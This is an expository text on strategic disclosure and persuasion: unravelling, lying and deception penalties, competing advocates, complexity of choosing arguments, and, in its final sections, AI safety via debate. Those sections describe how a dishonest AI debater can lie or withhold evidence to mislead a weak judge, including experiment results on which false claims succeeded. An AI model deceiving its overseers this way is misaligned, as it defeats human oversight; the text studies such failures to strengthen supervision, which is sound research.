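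Trusting judges, who draw no inference from silence, have much the same effect as uninformed participants in Dye's model. Suppose every participant is informed, so disclosure should unravel completely, but a share n of judges are trusting and estimate a silent participant's quality at 0.5. The other judges correctly estimate it at t/2, where t is the quality below which participants stay silent. If participants do not know which kind of judge to expect, t = n / (1 + n). The bottom third of participants therefore stay silent if half of the judges are trusting, and the bottom sixth if a fifth are.

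Evidence from outside the laboratory shows a different departure from theory. Smith reports that company managers publish bad forecasts more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain. Possible reasons include fear of lawsuits and the value of a reputation for openness. Both can apply even without a sceptical audience, as long as someone may find out later.

### Penalties for lying and for misleading

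Grossman's and Milgrom's sellers cannot lie, but they can try to mislead buyers with vague or partial statements. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) study a designer who penalises false statements and misleading ones separately. Their sender must always send a report, so the model does not cover silence.

One of their examples is a job applicant's résumé. Let θ be what the employer wants to know, such as how well the applicant would do the job, and let s be what the applicant knows about it. The literally true report is s + x, where x is the part of the applicant's grades and degrees that does not reflect ability. An applicant with flattering credentials can therefore mislead the employer by telling the exact truth. If r is the report and P(r) the employer's resulting estimate of θ, the applicant's payoff is

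P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E[θ | s])².

The first term is the benefit of a high estimate. The second is a penalty for lying, which grows with the distance from the literal truth. The third is a penalty for deception, which grows with the distance between the employer's estimate and the applicant's own. The numbers c and e are the weights on the two penalties.

Bertomeu and Cheynel find that a higher lying cost reduces exaggeration but also makes the report less informative. For example, suppose that the applicant knows θ exactly, that θ and x each have a variance of 1, that x averages zero and that e = 1. Their formulas then give:

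| Lying cost c | Average exaggeration | Share of the employer's uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.24 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 44% |

The employer expects the average exaggeration and subtracts it, so the exaggeration misleads nobody. A high lying cost does harm because it holds the applicant to the literal credentials, including x, which the employer cannot separate from ability. With no deception cost (e = 0), the applicant passes on all of x, and half of the uncertainty remains however high the lying cost is. Penalizing only false statements would change the tone of résumés without making them more informative.

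Very low lying costs are not a practical solution either. As c approaches zero with e fixed, the report reveals everything the applicant knows, but the exaggeration and the applicant's expected penalties grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel remark that a sender in this position would probably refuse to communicate if it could. To get nearly full revelation while keeping penalties bearable, they recommend high penalties for deception with some tolerance for literal untruth. An added penalty for reports that are both untrue and misleading can bring the sender's expected cost close to zero.

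An enforcer can penalise lying by comparing the report with the literal truth, much as Rahwan and Larson's verifier excludes anyone who makes up an argument. But penalising deception requires comparing the judge's estimate with what the speaker privately believed, which the public record does not show.

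## Whether an opponent will supply the missing argument

A judge who cannot tell what a participant is hiding may still learn it from an opponent. Defenders of free speech and of adversarial trials have long argued that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined when it does.

### Someone who wants the right verdict and can prove it

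The result in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) depends on some participant preferring the right decision, and being able to prove the missing fact, whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) puts this condition in terms of states of the world. If in every state some participant wants that state to be known, the participants reveal all the information in equilibrium.

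*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) contains a short proof for a judge with two options. Suppose a regulator should approve a drug if a number θ is above zero and reject it if θ is below zero. The company wants approval and a critic wants rejection. Both know θ and can prove it at no cost. If θ is above zero, no equilibrium can end in rejection, because the company could prove θ and get the drug approved. If θ is below zero, the critic can force a rejection by proving θ.

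The same reasoning applies to argumentation frameworks. Suppose two participants hold the same set of arguments A, and one wants the judge to accept α while the other wants the judge to reject it. If α is in the grounded extension of A, its supporter can reveal all of A, and nothing the opponent reveals or withholds can then change the verdict. If α is not in the grounded extension, the opponent can do the same. The verdict is therefore correct even if A contains arguments that indirectly defeat α, a case that the theorems about strategy-proofness exclude. Because the participants' interests are opposed, one of them has a motive to reveal everything, whereas Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy simply requires participants to do so.

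Rivalry also requires less of the judge than unravelling does. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the participants' preferences. If the judge is neither, competition is not generally enough, but sufficiently opposed interests reduce what the judge must know or infer. This matters because many people are not sceptical enough about silence, as Jin and colleagues found.

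### How much the opponent has to prove

Proving the whole truth may be impractical. Suppose a company says that none of the 200 patients in its trial had a serious side effect. To prove this, it would have to produce all 200 records, while a critic could refute it with one record of a serious side effect.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, show that this kind of refutation can be enough. They study participants who speak in turn and can prove only some of what they say, and ask when a judge can still reach full and correct conclusions. Surprisingly little has to be provable if the participants' preferences conflict, because someone will then want to correct any mistaken inference. The judge needs to know only that they conflict, whereas unravelling requires the judge to know which verdict each participant wants. One rule that works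 is to believe a particular party unless someone refutes that party's claim, as Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) summarise it in *Debates and Decisions*.

This rule could invite lies. The company in this example can say whatever it likes, and the judge will believe it if the critic has no answer, whereas Grossman's seller could not put a false number on the label. A false claim gains the company nothing if the critic can always find the record that refutes it, so the rule relies heavily on the critic being well informed.

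### When the judge does not know who is informed

*The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin 1994) models an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each side may or may not have evidence on a given point, and neither can prove that it has none. As in Dye's model, the arbitrator therefore cannot conclude from silence that a side is hiding unfavorable evidence. In the equilibrium Shin describes, each side reports only the evidence that helps it, and the arbitrator adjusts for how well informed the two sides are likely to be.

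A simplified case shows how this adjustment works. Suppose a single fact is equally likely to favour the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff knows it with probability p and the defendant with probability q, independently of each other, and each reveals it only if it helps. If both stay silent, the probability that the fact favours the plaintiff is

(1 − p) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)].

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this probability is one in six. Silence counts against the plaintiff because the plaintiff would probably have been able to prove a favourable fact. If the two parties are equally well informed, the arbitrator learns nothing from their silence.

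With the same values of p and q, we can compare how often an arbitrator finds for the wrong side:

| Arbitrator | Only the plaintiff speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|
| Draws no inference from silence and tosses a coin | 27.5% | 15% |
| Draws the correct inference | 5% | 5% |

The defendant's evidence nearly halves the trusting arbitrator's errors. It does not help the sceptical arbitrator, who already finds for the defendant whenever the plaintiff is silent. But a sceptical arbitrator has to know which side is better informed. One who mistakenly thinks it is the defendant, and so finds for the plaintiff when both are silent, is wrong 25% of the time.

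*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) points out that most research on several participants avoids this problem by assuming that all informed participants have the same information. That paper instead gives each participant a separate, imperfect signal about the truth.

### When more competition means more information

Gentzkow and Kamenica ask more generally when competing participants are sure to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Their participants know nothing at first. Each chooses which tests to run, and everyone sees the results. The model therefore applies to a company deciding whether to run a trial, not to one hiding a result.

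Their answer is a condition they call Blackwell-connectedness, after the statistician David Blackwell. It requires that, whatever the others reveal, each participant can add exactly enough information to produce any more informative outcome the group could produce together. Being able to reveal everything is not enough, because a participant may want to reveal only a little more.

If this condition holds, collusion never produces a more informative outcome than competition, whatever the participants want. To see why, suppose colluding participants would reveal more than they do in some competitive equilibrium. At least one of them must prefer the collusive outcome and could bring it about alone, so the competitive outcome was not an equilibrium. If the condition fails, competition produces less information than collusion for some preferences.

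Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two pharmaceutical companies, each selling a drug that works for any given consumer with probability 0.2. Half of consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can let consumers find out whether its drug works for them, or tell them nothing. The table gives the share of all consumers who buy from company 1, followed by the share who buy from company 2.

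| | Company 2 tells them nothing | Company 2 informs them |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 tells them nothing** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| **Company 1 informs them** | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company sells more by telling consumers nothing, whatever the other does. If they colluded, they would inform consumers and sell more in total. Competition suppresses information because each company can test only its own drug. If each could also test its rival's drug, it would gain by exposing the rival, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

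*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) lists economic models in which competition increases disclosure and others in which it reduces it. In the paper's own model, participants have exactly opposed interests and each can reveal everything. Each therefore does as well in any equilibrium as under full disclosure, because anyone who did worse would disclose everything. This argument no longer works when interests overlap. For instance, if running tests is expensive and everyone wants the results, each participant may leave the testing to the others.

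### When each side can make only one argument

In all of these results, participants can present as much evidence as they like. Glazer and Rubinstein instead limit a debate to two arguments in total and look for the rule that leads to the fewest wrong decisions.

In their model, the right decision depends on five aspects, numbered 1 to 5. Each is equally likely to support either debater, independently of the rest, so there are 32 equally likely combinations. The judge should side with the debater supported by at least three aspects. Both debaters know all five aspects and the judge knows none. A debater can prove that an aspect supports their own side, but cannot lie about an aspect or present one that supports the opponent.

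| Format | Who speaks | Fewest wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | One debater makes two arguments | 4 |
| Simultaneous | Each debater makes one argument, without hearing the other's | 5 |
| Sequential | One debater makes an argument and the other replies | 3 |

With one speaker, the obvious rule is to accept any two arguments. This gives 10 wrong decisions, one for each combination in which exactly two aspects support the speaker. The best rule requires both arguments to come from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5}. A speaker with three supporting aspects must have two in the same group and so always wins. A speaker with only two supporting aspects wins in four of the 10 combinations.

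Simultaneous debate is worse because neither side can respond to the other. In ten combinations under the best rule, each debater has to guess what the other will say, and the wrong side wins half the time.

In a sequential debate, this rule achieves the minimum of three:

| Opening argument | Replies that beat it | Aspects the first debater needs to win with it |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 | 1 and 2 |
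| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or aspect 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or aspect 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or aspect 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

A debater who opens with aspect 1, for example, wins only if aspect 2 also supports them, because otherwise the opponent can reply with 2. In effect, the first debater claims the support of two or three aspects but proves only one, and the opponent checks the rest. The rule fails in three cases. The first debater wins with the support of only aspects 1 and 2 or only aspects 3 and 4, and loses with the support of 1, 3 and 5.

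Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 counts as an answer to the other, although all five aspects have equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such a pair, because the choice of reply gives the judge information. A second debater who answers 1 with 3 would have answered with 2 if possible, so the judge can infer that 2 supports the first debater. That leaves only 4 and 5 unknown, and the first debater has a majority in three of the four remaining cases. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* uses this calculation to show that the judge would still want to follow the rule after hearing the arguments.

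People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student could answer with the report on either Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% thought Wednesday was the better answer, though it was no more important than Thursday. Someone who skips Wednesday seems to admit that Wednesday's report favoured the opponent's channel. Glazer and Rubinstein say this intuition needs more experiments, but suggest it may be a sensible response to limited time rather than a fallacy.

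Adding a second speaker can also lead to more wrong decisions if the rule is poor. Suppose the five aspects are cities, two of them in the Far East, and the judge requires a reply to come from the same group as the argument it answers. This rule leads to seven wrong decisions, while requiring a single speaker to present two cities from the same group would lead to only four.

Letting debaters make claims without proving them eliminates the errors. The first debater claims that three aspects support their side, and the second wins only by proving that one of the three supports the second debater's side instead. The first debater can make three true claims only if they have a majority; otherwise at least one claim is false, and the opponent can disprove it. One piece of evidence is then enough where three would otherwise be needed, much as in Lipman and Seppi's model. Glazer and Rubinstein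 set this format aside because they want to study how one argument can counter another.

### Where rivalry fails

Rahwan and Larson's chain of defeats meets only half of Milgrom and Roberts's condition. In the drug dispute, the critic would gain if the judge learned of the auditor's shares in the company, but only the company has that argument, and the company gains by hiding it. In a real dispute, the auditor would also know about its shares, but it would not want to discredit its own audit, so everyone who knew the fact would have a reason to keep quiet.

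A critic with so much to gain might look for the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 result by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that supports this. If an employer cannot observe how hard people search for information, two advocates with opposed interests can serve the employer better than one unbiased investigator. But even a motivated critic needs access to the records. A rule that let the critic inspect the auditor's holdings would satisfy the condition without requiring anyone to be honest.

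Knowledge may also be split between participants. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, each participant can reveal only one of two facts. They all want the public to know both facts, but would rather it knew neither than just one. No one gains by speaking alone, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to stay silent. In a dialogue, the two pieces of knowledge could be a rule and the fact that makes it relevant, as with the argument from pregnancy.

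Participants who disagree about the verdict may still share an interest in hiding something. Suppose two companies compete for the same contract with drugs that have the same side effect. Each attacks the other's prices and trial results, and neither mentions the side effect. A third company with a similar drug would probably stay silent too, but a patients' group that knew of the side effect could reveal it. Disclosure depends on whether at least one informed participant gains from it, so adding participants with the same interests does not help.

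Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when participants speak in turn, even someone who would like to reveal a fact may stay quiet for fear that doing so will prompt further disclosures and lead to a worse outcome than silence.

The debate in which one side names three aspects shows what happens when the opponent is poorly informed. Suppose the second debater fails to know each aspect with probability u, independently of the others, and the judge keeps to the same rule. A first debater with two supporting aspects adds one false one, and gets away with it with probability u. With one supporting aspect the probability is u², and with none it is u³. There are ten, five and one such combinations, so the expected number of wrong decisions out of 32 is

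10u + 5u² + u³.

This is about one if the opponent knows 90% of the aspects, and more than six if the opponent knows half. If the opponent knows less than about two-thirds of them, the judge would do better to dismiss the opponent and use the best rule for a single speaker, which gives four.

A well-informed opponent can also fail if the judge overlooks the decisive fact. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the audience can process everything it receives without effort, so no one can hide a rival's evidence among useless messages. That assumption fails when a company answers a critic's one damaging record with thousands of irrelevant ones and the judge cannot read them all.

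## How hard it is to choose what to say and what to withhold

A participant who argues selectively has to find a set of arguments that supports their claim and doesn't help the opponent, usually without knowing the opponent's arguments. If finding such a set were computationally hard enough, the difficulty might deter people from withholding arguments even when nobody could catch them. This idea comes from research on voting, where John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick argued in 1989 that people may not manipulate an election if working out how is too difficult.

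### A game with hidden arguments

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) studies a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent of some claim. The two parties share some facts and rules, and each also has private rules. They take turns adding any number of their private rules to the public record. A party loses if they cannot make the record support their side by the end of their turn.

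Their opening example is a murder case. The prosecutor says that the suspect's ID card was near the scene, and the suspect answers that someone stole it. Later the suspect claims to have been at a facility at the time. But nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so the alibi undermines the claim that the card was stolen. The prosecutor can make this argument only because the suspect mentioned the facility.

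Another of their examples is abstract, but a dispute over a drug's safety has the same structure. Both sides know that a trial found no serious side effects, that blood tests show little of the drug after an hour, and that each dose strains the liver. The company has three private rules:

- If a trial found no serious side effects, the drug is safe.
- If blood tests show little of the drug after an hour, it leaves the body quickly.
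- If the drug leaves the body quickly, it is safe.

The critic has two rules. If a drug leaves the body quickly, patients need many doses. If patients need many doses and each dose strains the liver, the drug is not safe. The company wins by stating only its first rule. If it states all three of its rules, it establishes that the drug leaves the body quickly, which is the premise the critic was missing.

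Saying as little as possible is not always enough either. In another example, the proponent has a rule that blocks one of the opponent's premises, and the claim survives only if the proponent states that rule too.

### Why choosing a move is NP-complete

The problem is easiest to state for abstract arguments. Let C be the arguments on the public record and P the proponent's private arguments. The proponent has to find out whether the judge would accept the claim given C ∪ I for some I ⊆ P. Checking one set is quick, because it only requires computing a grounded extension. But n private arguments have 2ⁿ subsets, about a thousand for 10 arguments and more than 10¹⁵ for 50.

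A problem is in P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if some method can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

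To show that choosing a move is NP-complete, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, translate a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a dialogue. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause. The translation works as follows:

1. For each variable x, the proponent privately holds two unconditional rules, one concluding x and the other concluding not-x.
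2. For each clause, three public rules state that any one of its three parts is enough to satisfy it.
3. A final public rule states that the proponent's claim holds if every clause is satisfied.

If the proponent asserts both x and not-x, the two conflict and neither is accepted. A winning move therefore has to choose one or the other for enough variables to satisfy every clause, so a method that always finds winning moves quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

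In this construction, a proponent who reveals everything contradicts themselves on every variable and proves nothing. Without such conflicts, the problem can be easy. Under the grounded semantics, if none of the proponent's private arguments indirectly defeats the claim, revealing more never hurts the claim, so the proponent needs to check only the set containing all their arguments. The same condition made full disclosure a dominant strategy for participants with a focal argument, so choosing a move can be hard only where that guarantee is missing.

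The opponent's problem is also NP-complete, even if the opponent only has to block the claim and does not have to prove the opposite. (The earlier paper had put this version in a different class, coNP-complete.)

### Collusion and espionage

In *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, Maher (2016) asks whether computational difficulty could discourage two kinds of cheating when lawyers or software agents argue for clients. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's arguments. In collusion, the two players agree on who will win and choose moves that make the dialogue look normal. Maher calls a game resistant if exploiting the corruption belongs to a harder class of problems than choosing an ordinary move.

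Under the grounded semantics, the game is resistant to both:

- **Ordinary play:** Choosing a move is NP-complete.
- **Collusion:** The players need a sequence of legal moves after which no set of the loser's remaining arguments would work. This problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP.
- **Espionage:** The spy needs a plan that wins whatever the other player does. This is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

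These comparisons rest on the widely held but unproven assumption that the classes really differ.

The results are more complicated under the stable semantics. A stable extension is a set of arguments that do not defeat one another but together defeat every argument outside the set. The two arguments about Nixon form a framework with two stable extensions, one for each argument. A proponent could want the judge to find the claim in every stable extension, in at least one, in more than half or in more than two-thirds. The game is resistant to espionage for all four aims, but resistance to collusion depends on the aim:

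| Where the proponent needs the claim | 2016 result | 2021 result | If players may not add unnecessary arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every extension | Not resistant | Not resistant | Resistant |
| In at least one extension | Not resistant | Resistant | Resistant |
| In more than half, or more than two-thirds | Resistant | Resistant | Resistant |

The second row changed because the 2021 chapter classifies collusion as a harder problem. Colluders must make sure that the opponent has no move left. When the proponent needs the claim to be in only one extension, the opponent has to remove it from all of them, and it is especially hard to check that no move does this.

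The last column comes from *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020), which identifies a form of collusion that the first model allowed. For example, the proponent claims that a client signed a contract, the opponent says the signature is forged, and the proponent produces a witness who saw the client sign. The opponent could win by citing border records that show the witness was abroad. But suppose that, along with the forgery argument, the opponent had volunteered that border records for that month are unreliable. This remark didn't help the opponent's case at the time, and it now defeats the opponent's best reply.

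Maher proves that a move with unnecessary arguments never does better than the same move without them, because a player can always add the extra arguments later if they turn out to be useful. An auditor can therefore ban such moves without harming honest players, and can enforce the ban using only the public record. But the record doesn't show whether a player who gave up really had no move left. Checking that requires access to the player's private arguments, as it did for Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy.

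No set of fair rules can expose all collusion. Governatori and colleagues describe a game in which the opponent has two possible replies, one leading to a win and the other to a loss. An honest opponent who does not know the proponent's arguments could choose either, so a fair rule cannot forbid the losing reply. A colluding opponent can therefore choose it on purpose.

The resistance results also do not cover ordinary withholding. Governatori and colleagues regard hiding arguments as an inherent part of adversarial argument, and this literature calls a player "honest" if they try to win without espionage or collusion. A company that hides the auditor's shareholding is honest in this sense. Resistance means that corruption is harder to exploit than ordinary play, which includes this kind of hiding.

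Even for espionage, the formal problem requires a plan that is certain to win, but a spy can benefit from much less. If the drug company learned of the critic's two rules, it would know at once not to mention how quickly the drug leaves the body. It could also ignore what it had learned and play as before, so espionage never makes the game harder for the spy.

### Guessing what the other side knows

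A strategist who cannot spy can still make an informed guess about what the opponent knows. Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, give an agent a model of its opponent's knowledge, which includes what the opponent believes about the agent, and so on. They develop three versions:

- The simplest treats the model as correct and uses it to find the best move.
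- The second allows for several possible opponents and gives each a probability.
- The third adds "virtual" arguments, which the agent does not know but presumes the opponent may have. They make the agent account for the risk of an unexpected reply.

Rienstra, Thimm and Oren implemented the models and tested them in dialogues, where the additions improved the agent's performance. An agent can therefore benefit from considering what its opponent knows, even without knowing it exactly.

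The drug company can use probabilities to decide whether to withhold the auditor's shareholding. Suppose it gets 0 if it reveals the shareholding and loses the case. If it stays silent, it gets 1 if the critic doesn't know about the shares and −3 if the critic does, because it then loses the case and damages its reputation. If q is the probability that the critic knows, silence has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − 3q = 1 − 4q. The company should therefore stay silent if q is below 25%, and a rough estimate of q may be enough to decide.

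Building a good model of an opponent can itself take a lot of computation. Hadjinikolis (2013), in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, uses an agent's past experience to predict what else an opponent is likely to know, given what the model already contains. The computation needed to find these likelihoods exactly grows exponentially with the amount of related information, so Hadjinikolis estimates them from random samples, using Monte Carlo simulation.

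Governatori and colleagues point out that using a model of the opponent does not change the worst-case difficulty of choosing a move. This may not matter to a strategist who only wants to do better than before.

### How much protection the difficulty gives

NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size. It does not show that any particular dispute is hard, and many disputes are small. The drug company has three private rules, so it has eight possible sets to consider. Even 20 private arguments give only about a million sets, which a computer can check quickly. Programs for 3-SAT and similar problems also solve many practical cases with thousands of variables by exploiting structure in those cases. Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case results may not reflect practical difficulty and call for experiments to compare the problems.

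A participant can sometimes decide what to withhold without any search. For example, a juror who wants a conviction can see immediately that mentioning the witness's poor eyesight would not help.

Even large NP-complete problems need not take exponential time. Many researchers had assumed that 3-SAT does, an assumption known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation found by their AI systems. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, presents a subexponential method, meaning that the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the number of variables n. For example, a running time of 2^√n would mean about a thousand steps for 100 variables, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2^n. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, many hardness results for other problems relied on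 the hypothesis and have now lost that support. Whether P equals NP, and so whether 3-SAT has a polynomial method, remains open.

The refutation matters most for choosing a move under the grounded semantics, where the translation from 3-SAT is no longer a reason to think that the problem takes exponential time. The same applies to the NP-complete cases under the stable semantics, such as when a proponent needs the claim in only one extension. But the refutation does not guarantee that these problems can be solved in subexponential time, because translating a dispute into 3-SAT may produce a formula with far more variables than the dispute has arguments, which could cancel the gain.

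The new algorithm does not directly solve the harder problems of collusion and espionage. Maher's resistance results still hold, because they assume only that the complexity classes differ, and a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT is compatible with that. But if P were proved equal to NP, choosing a move and colluding under the grounded semantics would both take polynomial time, and the game would no longer be resistant to collusion in Maher's sense.

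Where the difficulty is real, it also affects people who are not trying to mislead anyone. A speaker with a true claim and some conflicting evidence may have to search for a set of arguments that leaves the claim accepted. An opponent trying to expose a bad argument has to search for a combination of arguments that defeats it, and a debater in an AI debate may be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's case. If one side has much more computing power than the other, a harder problem may increase its advantage. Participants who follow the exhaustive strategy do not have to search for a winning selection, because they state every relevant argument the protocol allows, whichever side it helps.

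## AI debate: guarantees that allow for a dishonest debater

A well-informed opponent can make up for a participant's dishonesty, and one proposal for supervising AI systems relies on this. Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers, which stops working when the answers are too complicated for people to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, therefore suggest having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who is less capable than either of them. The game has four steps:

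1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge decides who won, for example by asking which debater said the most useful true thing.

One debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, and after training the system can answer questions without a debate. The proposal's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy for both debaters may be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

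### Two meanings of soundness and completeness

AI debate researchers also prove soundness and completeness, but they take the terms from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines both properties for a defender A, an opponent B and a judge, using probabilities c and s with c > 1/2 > s.

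- Debate completeness: if the claim is true, the judge accepts it with probability at least c when the honest A debates any opponent B′.
- Debate soundness: if the claim is false, the judge accepts it with probability at most s when any defender A′ debates the honest B.

Black and Hunter use the words differently, as does other work on inquiry dialogues, such as *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments* (2015). In plain terms, the four definitions are:

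| | Dialogue | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Whatever the dialogue accepts, the participants' pooled knowledge also supports | A debater defending a false claim loses to an honest opponent |
| Completeness | Whatever the pooled knowledge supports, the dialogue also accepts | A debater defending a true claim can win whatever the opponent does |
| Who has to cooperate | Both participants | Only the debater on the side of the truth |

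The debate definitions allow for the kind of participant who makes Black and Hunter's theorems fail. A′ and B′ can follow any strategy, including one that lies, bluffs or withholds arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow them unlimited computing time. But each guarantee requires one debater who is honest and able to carry out the honest strategy. If the defender lies and the opponent doesn't challenge the lie, neither guarantee applies.

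An honest debater in this sense follows the strategy that the protocol prescribes for the side with the truth. Irving and colleagues expect good debaters to pursue a single line of argument and leave out most other relevant points, so this strategy is very different from an exhaustive one.

The standard of correctness also differs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the right answer as the output of a computation that can consult human judgement at individual steps, so a claim counts as true if it would pass a careful human check of every step. Human judgement can be wrong, just as the participants' pooled beliefs can.

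If c = 1 and s = 0, the honest debater always wins, so honesty is a dominant strategy for the debater on the side of the truth.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

The theorem in the 2018 proposal replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, and gives the debaters, Alice and Bob, unlimited computing power. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. The more statements they can make, the harder the questions the judge can settle:

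- **None:** The judge computes H(q) alone, which is enough for problems in P.
- **One:** Alice supplies a statement x, such as a solution that the judge can check. The answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x) = 1. This covers problems in NP.
- **Two:** Bob can reply with y, and the answer is yes if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. This covers the class Σ₂ᵖ.
- **Polynomially many:** The formula continues to alternate between ∃ and ∀. This covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

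Here ∃x means that Alice can find a suitable statement, and ∀y means that it works whatever Bob replies. The proof relies on the standard result that every problem in PSPACE is equivalent to an alternating formula of this kind. If the formula is true, Alice can answer anything Bob says, and if it is false, Bob can answer anything Alice says.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose that Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each step she has to split her disputed total into two halves, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

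| Disputed claim | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each split adds up to the disputed total, and that 15 is 3 × 5 and so not prime. Alice cannot avoid this ending, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too. Each round halves the range, so 100 rounds are enough for the roughly 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰.

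Half of the figures Alice gives in her splits are correct, but Bob can still win by exposing one false claim and ignoring everything else she says. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose credit for each opposing argument they fail to answer. Irving and colleagues think human judges may find their rule unintuitive, especially if the argument Bob ignores is emotionally convincing. The rule also needs adjusting for cases that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, where refuting one piece should not decide the debate. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker has overstated it.

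Bob has to know which half is wrong, and for large numbers this takes an enormous amount of computation. Irving and colleagues therefore call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. A real debater may be unable to find the false step. Later protocols, such as the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), try to address this.

The debaters in the theorem also have no private information. The answer can be computed from the question, so with unlimited computing power Bob can work out anything Alice knows. In the drug dispute, by contrast, only the company knew about the auditor's shares, and no protocol could make disclosure a dominant strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage of AI systems over people will probably come less from computation than from facts they have learned and people have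 not. If two debaters have learned different facts, one may again know something the other cannot work out.

### When an omission does no harm

In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, the debaters recommend a holiday, and each turn leaves out something important that the next speaker supplies. Alice proposes Alaska without mentioning Bali. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, without mentioning that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Alice points this out without mentioning that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so Bob does.

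This works as long as the opponent can name what is missing and the judge can check it. If Alice alone knew about the passport and wanted the traveller to go to Bali, nobody would mention it. If Bob named the problem but the judge couldn't check it, the judge couldn't tell which of them was right. Irving and colleagues give the example that debating whether a coin shows heads or tails is useless if nobody ever uncovers it.

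"AI safety via debate" tested selective disclosure in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they took turns revealing. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. In a debate against a liar who had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could switch to a different false digit during the debate.

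In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, an honest debater would have to show an empty spot where an 8 has a line. Black and Hunter's protocol has a similar gap, since it does not let the patient's agent say that the patient is not pregnant.

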